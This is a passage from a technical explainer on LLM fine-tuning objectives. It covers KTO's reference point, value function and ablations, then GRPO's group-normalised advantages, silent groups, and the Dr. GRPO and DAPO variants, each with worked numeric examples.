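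If developers have already run SFT on the desirable answers and use the result as the reference model, the estimate of z₀ soon approaches zero, so they can set z₀ to 0 and avoid the extra computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary when there is no such SFT stage.

During each update, the software treats z₀ as a constant and does not backpropagate through it, so the gradient ignores how changing the parameters would change z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this to keep training stable. Backpropagating through z₀ could also let training reduce the loss on undesirable answers by raising z₀, which means drifting away from the reference model. The drawback of treating z₀ as a constant is that nothing in KTO's gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model the way PPO's KL penalty does, because z₀ affects only how strongly each example changes the policy.

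### What a training step does

For a single answer, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

± λ_y · β · σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) · ∇log π(y|x)

with a plus sign for a desirable answer and a minus sign for an undesirable one. A good answer therefore always gets a push upwards and a bad one a push downwards, even when z₀ is badly wrong. The factor σ(1 − σ) is largest at the reference point, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

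This example uses β = 0.1, λ_D = λ_U = 1 and z₀ = 1, with the log ratios from the DPO example now belonging to two unrelated answers. The desirable answer has r = +2, which is 1 nat above the reference point. Its value is σ(0.1) = 0.525, its loss is 0.475 and its gradient weight is 0.1 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.0249. The undesirable answer has r = −3, which is 4 nats below the reference point. Its value is σ(0.4) = 0.599, its loss is 0.401 and its gradient weight is 0.0240.

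Now suppose the policy has drifted further and z₀ is 4. The desirable answer is still 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, but its log-ratio is now 2 nats below the reference point, so its loss rises to 0.550. The undesirable answer's loss falls to 0.332, although its probability has not changed.

KTO differs most from DPO on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. With β = 0.1, a desirable answer 30 nats below the reference point has a loss of 0.953 but a gradient weight of only 0.0045. A DPO pair with a margin of −3 after scaling by β, which is equally bad, has a weight of 0.095, about 21 times as much. KTO therefore learns little from such examples, which may help if their labels are wrong and hurt if they are merely difficult.

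Because KTO scores answers separately, its loss also responds differently from DPO's to likelihood displacement. DPO's loss is the same whether the log ratios of the good and bad answers are +2 and −3 or −10 and −15. With z₀ at 0, KTO's combined loss on the two answers rises from 0.876 in the first case to 0.913 in the second. The rise is small because the fall in the bad answer's probability offsets most of the effect of the good answer becoming less likely. Displacement can still occur under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable answers both decline if the learning rate is too high.

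### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also use prospect theory to explain why earlier methods work. They define a family of human-aware losses, or HALOs, which have the form

average over the data of a · v(r − E_Q[r]) + C

Here r is the log ratio, possibly multiplied by a factor such as β. Q is a distribution over answers, and the average reward under Q is the reference point. The value function v must never decrease as the reward rises. a is a non-zero coefficient that may differ between examples, and C is a constant set by the data. Of Q, v, a and C, only Q may depend on the policy or the reference model. So when the policy and the reference model are identical, every reward is 0 and the loss is the same number whichever model is used. The SFT loss fails this test because it still varies from model to model in that case.

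KTO fits the definition with the policy as Q and a logistic v. To fit DPO into it, the proof treats the rejected answer as part of the prompt, so each preference pair becomes a single example with the preferred answer as the output. Q puts all its probability on the rejected answer, so the reference point is that answer's reward. With v = log σ, a = −1 and C = 0, the formula is exactly DPO's loss.

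The proof for PPO's clipped loss is harder and covers only one update, with the sampled answers and their advantages held fixed. It works token by token, with the old policy as the reference model. It sets the reference point to exactly zero by averaging the log ratio of new to old probability over a mixture of the two policies. Such a mixture exists because the average is never negative under the new policy, where it is a KL divergence, and never positive under the old one. If the averages were 0.3 and −0.2, for instance, a mixture of 40% new and 60% old would average to zero. The value of a token is then the ratio of its new probability to its old one, capped at 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and floored at 1 − ε if it is negative, where ε is PPO's clipping limit. Multiplying this value by minus the advantage gives PPO's loss.

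The proof is sound, but this Q was chosen only to make the algebra work, and it is hard to see it as anyone's idea of a normal answer. The definition also requires very little of v, which need not be curved or steeper for losses than for gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately leave the curvature open, partly because some people avoid risk for both gains and losses. Knowing that a loss function is a HALO is therefore almost no help in judging whether it is loss-averse.

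To test whether being a HALO matters in practice, the researchers compared two HALOs with two other losses. The HALOs were DPO and a simplified PPO that runs on stored answers with rewards of +1 and −1. The other two were SLiC and conditional SFT, which puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each training answer and asks for good ones after training. They trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models of 13 billion parameters and above. Four losses is a small sample, and they differ in much besides whether they are HALOs. It may be more striking that the simplified PPO, which uses no learned rewards, matched DPO on every model except the largest. That result encouraged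 the researchers to design a loss for binary labels.

The KTO paper also argues for modelling value directly because preferences do not determine it. Suppose one prompt has two answers with rewards of 2 and −3, and another has two answers with rewards of 12 and 7. Bradley-Terry gives both prompts the same preference probability because the gap is 5 in each. But with a reference point of 0, the first prompt has one gain and one loss, while the second has two gains. A method that fits only preferences cannot distinguish these cases. The argument depends on the reference point staying fixed when the rewards shift, which the paper's current version assumes explicitly. If the reference point were the average reward of the available answers, it would shift with the rewards, and both prompts would have one gain and one loss of the same size.

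### How much loss aversion is left?

With KTO's default settings, λ_D = λ_U = 1, a good answer and a bad answer at the same distance from the reference point produce equally strong gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes these default values, but it explains KTO with the idea that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up. Raheja and Pochhi also describe KTO's losses as asymmetric, "reflecting loss aversion".

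One asymmetry remains at the default settings, and it works against loss aversion. Because z₀ is never negative, bad answers move far from the reference point sooner than good ones, so their gradient weight shrinks sooner. Suppose z₀ is 10, a good answer has an implied reward of +20 and a bad answer has −20. The good answer is 10 nats from the reference point and has a gradient weight of 0.0197. The bad answer is 30 nats away and has a weight of 0.0045, less than a quarter as much. The effect disappears when z₀ is close to zero.

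Even when λ_D and λ_U are unequal, they work differently from Tversky and Kahneman's λ, which makes a single value curve steeper below the reference point than above it. In KTO, the value of a desirable answer is symmetric: with β at 0.1 and λ_D at 1, rising 10 nats above z₀ adds 0.231 and falling 10 nats below it subtracts the same amount. Changing λ_D stretches both sides equally. The two weights therefore set how much each label counts, much as duplicating some of the examples would. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the weights would correspond to λ at the end of successful training, when every desirable answer is above the reference point and every undesirable one below. To get loss aversion during training as well, they suggest giving a desirable answer a higher λ_D whenever it is below the reference point, but leave this to future work.

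In practice, developers mostly need the weights to correct for an unequal number of good and bad examples. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the recommended setting is

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D)/(λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

With 2,000 liked and 8,000 disliked answers, if λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 4 and 6. The liked answers then have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. Giving losses 2.25 times the total weight of gains would require a λ_D of about 1.8, well below that range.

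The range comes from experiments. On subsets of three human-feedback datasets, a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of desirable answers worked best, whichever label was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, 1 to 1 worked best. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but they report no experiment on this.

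A λ of 2.25 may not be the right target anyway. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three later estimates of people's average λ. One analysis of 150 studies found 1.96, and another of 17 studies found 1.31. A re-analysis of the larger set found only 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering, which is not significantly different from 1, the value for no loss aversion. These estimates all concern money, whereas the "outcome" in KTO is a change in a model's log probability, which users never observe. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles.

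### What happens when parts of the loss change

The best evidence on which parts of prospect theory matter comes from ablations, which change one part of a method at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback, then tested it on maths word problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). They kept λ_U at 1 and used equal numbers of good and bad answers.

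| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO (β = 0.1, λ_D = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave value (log σ, as in DPO) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Risk-neutral value (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| β = 0.50 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| λ_D = 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
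| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Small differences between these scores are weak evidence. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. The standard error of one score would then be about 3.5 points, so the 4-point drop from fixing the reference point at 0 could be mostly chance, although BBH fell by a similar 3.6 points. The results for β also differ in direction between the two benchmarks.

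The shape of the value function matters more. Replacing the logistic curve with log σ, which is concave everywhere, lowered KTO's scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, leaving them close to DPO's in the same experiment (40.0 and 44.1). A straight line did about as badly on GSM8K and collapsed on BBH. Both results agree with prospect theory's claim that sensitivity diminishes in both directions, but they also have a simpler, non-psychological explanation. Under log σ, a good answer keeps a large weight in the gradient however far it is below the reference point. Under a straight line, every example always keeps its full weight, even a bad answer that the policy has already learned to avoid. The logistic curve avoids both problems because it is bounded, and any other bounded curve might do as well.

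These results do not support loss aversion. Setting λ_D to 0.5 counts bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, the closest of the four versions to the human median of 2.25, and it gave by far the lowest BBH score, 30.5. Counting good answers twice as heavily as bad ones also hurt performance, and the neutral setting was best on both benchmarks. Mild loss aversion, with λ_D at 0.75, did little harm. Setting λ_D to 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, lost 7.2 points on BBH, consistent with the finding that equal weights suit UltraFeedback.

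The paper's claim that changing the design makes KTO significantly worse is too broad. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 57.3 and 58.6 whatever the design. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, standard KTO scored 31.2, below both the concave version (36.6) and the original SFT model (36.3). The risk-neutral version collapsed on BBH but still beat the SFT model by 10.3% to 6.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended instructions.

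Evidence from image generation also favours the S-shaped curve. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion v1-5 in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* and compared concave, convex and logistic value functions. The logistic function, which is S-shaped, worked best. They call the concave function loss-averse because it is steeper below the reference point than above it, and note that it makes their objective resemble DPO's.

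By that standard, DPO is more loss-averse than KTO. With DPO's value function, log σ, moving a margin from 0 to +1 adds 0.38 to the value, while moving it from 0 to −1 subtracts 0.62. A move of 3 adds 0.64 or subtracts 2.36. With KTO's default value function, equal moves in either direction change the value by the same amount. So in this comparison, KTO improves on DPO partly by removing an asymmetry that Kahneman and Tversky's theory would predict.

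Binary labels can also work without prospect theory. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from an ordinary classifier that predicts "good" or "bad" from the reward, β times the log ratio. They prove that its total loss on a good and a bad answer to the same prompt always exceeds DPO's loss on the pair, so lowering the classifier's loss also limits DPO's. For the displaced pair with log ratios of −10 and −15 and β at 0.1, DPO's loss is 0.474 and the classifier's is 1.51. Subtracting a constant from both rewards before classifying them can bring the two losses closer. The best constant is the midpoint between the rewards, here −1.25, which lowers the classifier's loss to 1.15.

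That constant, which Jung and colleagues call the reward shift, plays the same role as KTO's reference point. They estimate it from the average rewards of good and bad answers, so unlike z₀ it can be negative. Adding it clearly improved the plain classifier on two preference datasets, and the result performed on par with DPO and KTO. Yet the classifier's loss uses log σ, the same concave curve that did badly in KTO's ablation. The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain these conflicting results, because Jung and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers and the concave version of KTO also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, at 7.4% against 12.5%. The models and training settings differed, but the reference point may be part of the reason, because a concave loss reacts strongly to answers far below the reference point. A poorly placed reference point therefore does more damage than it would under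 a curve that flattens out.

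## How does GRPO replace the critic with a group of samples?

GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with their average. This is more direct than KTO's approach, which estimates a reference point from mismatched prompts and answers. GRPO has to generate more text per prompt than PPO, but it has no critic to train.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem, the group size G is 8, and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A snapshot of the current policy, π_old, writes eight answers, and two of them are right. The rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

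A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the two right answers together get as much positive weight as the six wrong ones get negative weight.

GRPO gives an answer's advantage to every token in it. *DeepSeekMath* defines the objective to maximise as

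J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [min(ρ_t · A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_t]

The outer sum runs over the answers in the group and the inner sum over the tokens of each answer, where |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. ρ_t is a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π_old, so it equals 1 before the first update. The minimum and the clip come from PPO. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a right answer is 1.2 times as likely as it was under π_old, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. For a token in a wrong answer, lowering its probability adds nothing once the ratio reaches 0.8. Clipping applies only to moves in the direction that the advantage favours, so if a token in a right answer has become half as likely, the gradient still raises its probability.

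Clipping matters only if developers make several updates on the same batch of answers. The original DeepSeekMath run made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

The last term, β · D_t, is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO estimates the KL divergence at each token as

D_t = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where both probabilities belong to the sampled token. A token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gives 0.19, one that has become half as likely gives 0.31, and one that hasn't changed gives 0. Over tokens drawn from the policy, the ratio π_ref/π averages exactly 1, so the first and last terms cancel on average and leave the mean of log(π/π_ref), which is the KL divergence. The extra terms stop the estimate from going negative on individual tokens, as the plain log ratio does whenever a token has become less likely.

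PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, so it doesn't enter the advantage. DeepSeekMath set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. It also tried an iterative version that retrained the reward model between rounds and replaced the reference model with the current policy each time. The penalty then limits only how far the policy drifts from the latest reference model, so total drift from the original model can keep growing.

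### Why a group mean can serve as a baseline

Without a baseline, the training step would multiply the gradient of each answer's log probability by its reward. Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average step unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The baseline b multiplies a term that averages to zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the average step. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof token by token. The baseline does change how noisy the step is. Without a baseline, if a right answer scored 101 and a wrong one 100, every sampled answer would get a huge push upwards, and training would depend on those pushes cancelling out over many samples. Subtracting the average leaves only the difference between right and wrong answers.

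The proof requires that b not depend on the answer being scored. A group's mean includes that answer's own reward, but this is harmless because it only scales the advantage by a constant. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average of the other answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the full mean gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. For a right answer in the example, the other seven rewards have a mean of 1/7, so its RLOO advantage is 0.857, and 7/8 of that is 0.75. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, scales each prompt's update by a different amount.

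The group mean is a rough estimate of the policy's expected reward on a prompt. If the policy's true success rate is 25%, the mean of eight samples has a standard error of 0.15. A well-trained critic could be more accurate by drawing on what it learned from other prompts.

A critic also makes a prediction at every token. If an answer has nine sound steps and then a mistake, a good critic's prediction falls at the mistake, and the tokens there get most of the penalty. GRPO gives all ten steps the same −0.58. Over many samples, some of the undeserved penalty averages out because sound steps also appear in correct answers, where they get +1.73. But GRPO still can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single answer.

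DeepSeekMath also tested a version of GRPO that scores each step of an answer. It normalises the step scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. If an answer's three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.4 and −1.2, the tokens in those steps get advantages of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.2 respectively. This version did better than the one with a single score per answer in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it requires a reward model that can score individual steps.

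### The first results

In its main experiment, DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, after SFT on maths. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model also improved on maths benchmarks that had no questions in the GRPO training data, including Chinese ones. These scores were strong for an open model in early 2024 and are now of historical interest. They don't show whether GRPO beats PPO, because they compare GRPO only with the SFT model it started from.

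To find out what had improved, the researchers sampled several answers per problem and checked whether the most common answer was right and whether any answer was right. GRPO raised the first figure but not the second. The trained model found right answers more reliably on problems that the SFT model could already solve some of the time, but there was no sign that it could solve new ones. The researchers suggest that this may be due to their setup, which reused SFT questions and sampled answers in a simple way. The result is also consistent with the loss, which can reinforce a right answer only if the policy produces one.

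### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every answer's difference from it is zero. The differences are also zero if all eight are wrong. In both cases the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which software treats as an advantage of zero. The group then contributes nothing except the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent.

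If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the answers in a group of G samples are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Their advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from their rewards. At a 50% success rate, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups of 8. At 5%, about 66% of groups are all wrong (0.95⁸ = 0.663), so two thirds of the work on such a prompt is wasted. With DeepSeekMath's 64 samples per group, that share falls to about 4% at the same success rate.

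Bay and Yearick estimated how common this is on Big-Math, a public set of 215,608 maths problems that records Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem over 64 attempts. They calculate that 44% of groups would be silent with 8 samples, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. They call 11.2% of the problems silent at any group size, because the model solved them either never or every time. This is a slight overstatement, because a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of 1% or 2%.

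When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, accuracy gives no training signal, but adding a second, smaller reward can create an unhelpful one. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, and two answers earn it. The mean is 0.0025, the standard deviation is 0.00433 and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if only the two short answers had been right. *EFRame* (2025) warns that rewards for length or format dominate whenever accuracy doesn't vary within a group, so it uses right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

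### What the division does

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like routine rescaling, but it determines how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick's group-standard-deviation identity makes this exact for 0-or-1 rewards. Let k of the G answers be right. The mean is then k/G and the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k))/G

A right answer has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/s and a wrong one has −(k/G)/s. Let g₊ be the average gradient of the log probability over the right answers and g₋ the average over the wrong ones. Adding up the contributions of all the answers and dividing by G gives

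update = [k(G − k)/(G²s)] · (g₊ − g₋) = s · (g₊ − g₋)

The update therefore points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and the standard deviation, s, sets its strength. Without GRPO's division by s, the strength would be s², so dividing once leaves s.

| Right answers out of 8 | Strength with division (s) | Strength without (s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
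| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

An evenly split group has the most influence in both columns. It counts 1.5 times as much as a group with one right answer when the division is used, and 2.3 times as much without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the common description that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only for the rarer kind of answer. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets +2.65, but the seven wrong ones get just −0.38 each. The advantages in that group average 0.66 in size, against 1 in an evenly split group. GRPO favours very easy and very hard prompts only in comparison with a method that aims at average accuracy.

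That comparison is clearest for very large groups, where Bay and Yearick use an earlier result by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Without the division, training raises the average success rate p. With it, training raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to its term in the average, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. This weighting may well suit a developer who wants progress on hard problems, although prompts that the policy has nearly mastered get the same extra weight.

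Smaller groups weaken the effect, because so many of the groups at the extremes are silent. At a 5% success rate, a group of 8 delivers on average only 54% of the update that a very large group would. Bay and Yearick turn this into a group-size law. To come within a fraction δ of the large-group update, a prompt needs roughly

G ≥ 1/(8δ · p(1 − p))

The formula is too optimistic for hard and easy prompts, so the exact figures are more useful:

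| Success rate | Silent groups at G = 8 | G for 95% of the full update (formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11 (10) |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 14 (12) |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 36 (28) |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 69 (53) |

A single group size for all prompts therefore uses more samples than necessary on prompts of medium difficulty and too few on the rest. The law gives the number of samples needed to approximate the large-group update, but it doesn't show that the extra samples are worth the compute.

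The identity is algebraic and holds for any model, but only for 0-or-1 rewards and the first update on a fresh batch. It also leaves out the KL penalty and the division by answer length. Bay and Yearick tested its consequences in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, using a single adjustable number for each prompt instead of a language model. With groups of 8, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update when rewards were divided by the standard deviation and 14.3% when they weren't. The large-group formulas had predicted 24.7% and 13.9%, so the difficulty weighting is present but mild at ordinary group sizes. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may reflect step size, since s² is at most half of s. Because nothing learned on one simulated prompt carries over to another,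 the simulation can't show which weighting produces the better language model.

### Dr. GRPO: removing both divisors

Liu, Chen and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation and by answer length, |y_i|, in GRPO's objective. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. In the example, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

Because GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 takes a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. A right answer gets a stronger push per token when it is short. The policy should therefore learn to give shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

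Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias partly explains why answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without prior SFT, grew steadily longer during training. Many had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. They trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly, but once progress slowed, GRPO's answers kept growing and Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Dr. GRPO also prevented growth in length that occurred under GRPO.

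*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument about length. It reports that models fine-tuned with a simpler method gave longer outputs when they trained on both right and wrong answers than when they trained on right ones only. Wrong answers therefore seem to cause much of the growth. The bias also appears in PPO code. Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations, and all divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it.

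The main reason to use Dr. GRPO is to save tokens. *What Broke & Why* recommends it when answers are getting longer but no more accurate, which fits the experiments. There is less reason to expect it to improve accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same pattern of results after removing the length bias, which might have distorted the comparison.

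Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the other divisor, the standard deviation, in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, which tried many such changes one at a time in a single codebase. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 maths problems, with eight answers per problem. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when the rewards in a group were nearly all the same, as on the easy set, which is when a tiny standard deviation inflates the advantages most.

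Yet their preferred recipe still divides by a standard deviation. It subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, which keeps the size of the updates steady without favouring some prompts over others. Combined with a change to how the loss treats length, this recipe beat both GRPO and DAPO on average over six maths benchmarks. The result supports Dr. GRPO's claim that dividing by each group's standard deviation favours some prompts more than it supports removing the division entirely, though all the evidence comes from one family of models.

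### DAPO: silent groups, clipping and the KL term

Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with a disappointing replication. *DAPO* (2025) reports that plain GRPO took the Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 30% on AIME 2024, a demanding maths competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. The team then added changes one after another:

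| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + filtering silent groups | 50 |

Filtering out silent groups, which the DAPO team calls dynamic sampling, came with the largest gain. The software keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Without this filtering, silent groups fill part of the batch but contribute nothing, so the average update is smaller and noisier. The problem grows during training as the policy masters more prompts. Dynamic sampling doesn't change the update from a mixed group, including its division by the standard deviation, so DAPO keeps GRPO's difficulty weighting. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO,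 GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra generation adds computation, though the DAPO team found that training reached the same accuracy sooner.

DAPO changes the clipping to address a loss of variety. In the team's early runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The team blamed the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops. Rare tokens that lead to right answers therefore become more likely only slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let tokens disappear. The difference compounds over rounds. After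 ten rounds at the limit, a token that started at 0.01 would reach 0.062 under the old rule and 0.118 under the new one. Entropy stayed higher in the DAPO runs, and Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that a higher limit helped models that had already been through post-training to explore.

To deal with length, DAPO divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group. In a group with one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, GRPO gives each token of the first answer a weight of 1/200 and each token of the second 1/1,800, while DAPO gives every token 1/1,000. Within a group, this has the same effect as Dr. GRPO's fix, but the DAPO team made the change for a different reason. They thought GRPO penalized long answers full of gibberish too lightly and learned too little from good long ones. The change added only one point, although the team says it made training steadier. Liu, Liu and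 colleagues found that the change helped base models but did little for models that had already been post-trained.

Two of the gains in the table come from handling very long answers differently. By default, GRPO penalized any answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving such answers out of the loss added six points, the second-largest gain. The final version instead applies a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480.

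DAPO also removes the KL penalty, as does Dr. GRPO. The DAPO team reasons that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. This argument depends on the quality of the verifier and applies only to the abilities it tests. Neither paper reports a comparison with and without the penalty.

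The table is weaker evidence about each change than it appears, because the team added the changes in only one order. The eight points for dynamic sampling are its effect on top of all the other changes, and it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. All the scores also come from one base model and a competition with only 30 problems. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem reduces random variation from sampling but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. The results do show that the full recipe can work much better than plain GRPO, and that seemingly routine details account for much of the difference.

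### What GRPO converges to

With a KL penalty in place, PPO and DPO share a target, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. GRPO has a reward term and a KL penalty too, so one might expect it to have the same target. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that it doesn't. They look for a stationary policy, one that GRPO's update would leave unchanged, and find that each answer it can produce must satisfy

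π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

Here A(y) is the average advantage answer y would get in groups sampled from π. An answer with an average advantage of zero keeps its reference probability, and one with a positive average advantage becomes more likely. Since A(y) depends on π, the equation describes an equilibrium and doesn't give π directly. At that equilibrium, every answer's average advantage must be less than β.

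One source of the difference is the KL penalty. GRPO's estimator has the right average value, but its gradient doesn't match that of the true KL divergence. The sampled answers stay fixed during an update, so the gradient ignores that a changed policy would write different ones. For a sampled answer, the true KL divergence would pull the log probability down with a strength of log(π/π_ref), while GRPO's penalty uses 1 − π_ref/π. If the answer has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, those strengths are 4.6 and 0.99. If it has become 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99, and the negative values push the log probability up. GRPO's penalty is therefore weaker than the true KL divergence when the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference model does, and much stronger when the policy makes it much less likely. Vojnovic and Yun identify GRPO's penalty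 gradient as that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

The other source is the division by the standard deviation, which removes all information about the size of the rewards. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 5%. For large groups and fixed rewards, Vojnovic and Yun's formula and the standard one give these final probabilities for the better answer:

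| Reward gap | β | Standard optimum | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 6.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.9% | 54.8% |

With a verifier's rewards of 0 and 1 and DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, GRPO's optimum is practically the same as the standard one. With a reward model, the two can differ widely. If the reward model scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50, the standard optimum barely shifts toward the first, whereas GRPO learns to give the first almost every time. This gets worse as the policy comes to favor one answer, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks and the penalty then counts for less against the reward.

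Small groups change the model somewhat less. In a group of two, the better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse gets −1, so GRPO becomes a pairwise comparison method, similar to DPO. In the same example with β at 0.04, the model ends up giving the better answer 96% of the time if that answer always wins the comparison, and 81% of the time if the rewards are noisy and it wins only 60% of comparisons.

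Developers can get the standard optimum by dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and multiplying the penalty by π/π_old, which corrects its gradient. DAPO and Dr. GRPO set β to zero, which removes the penalty, so their objectives no longer balance reward against staying close to the reference model.

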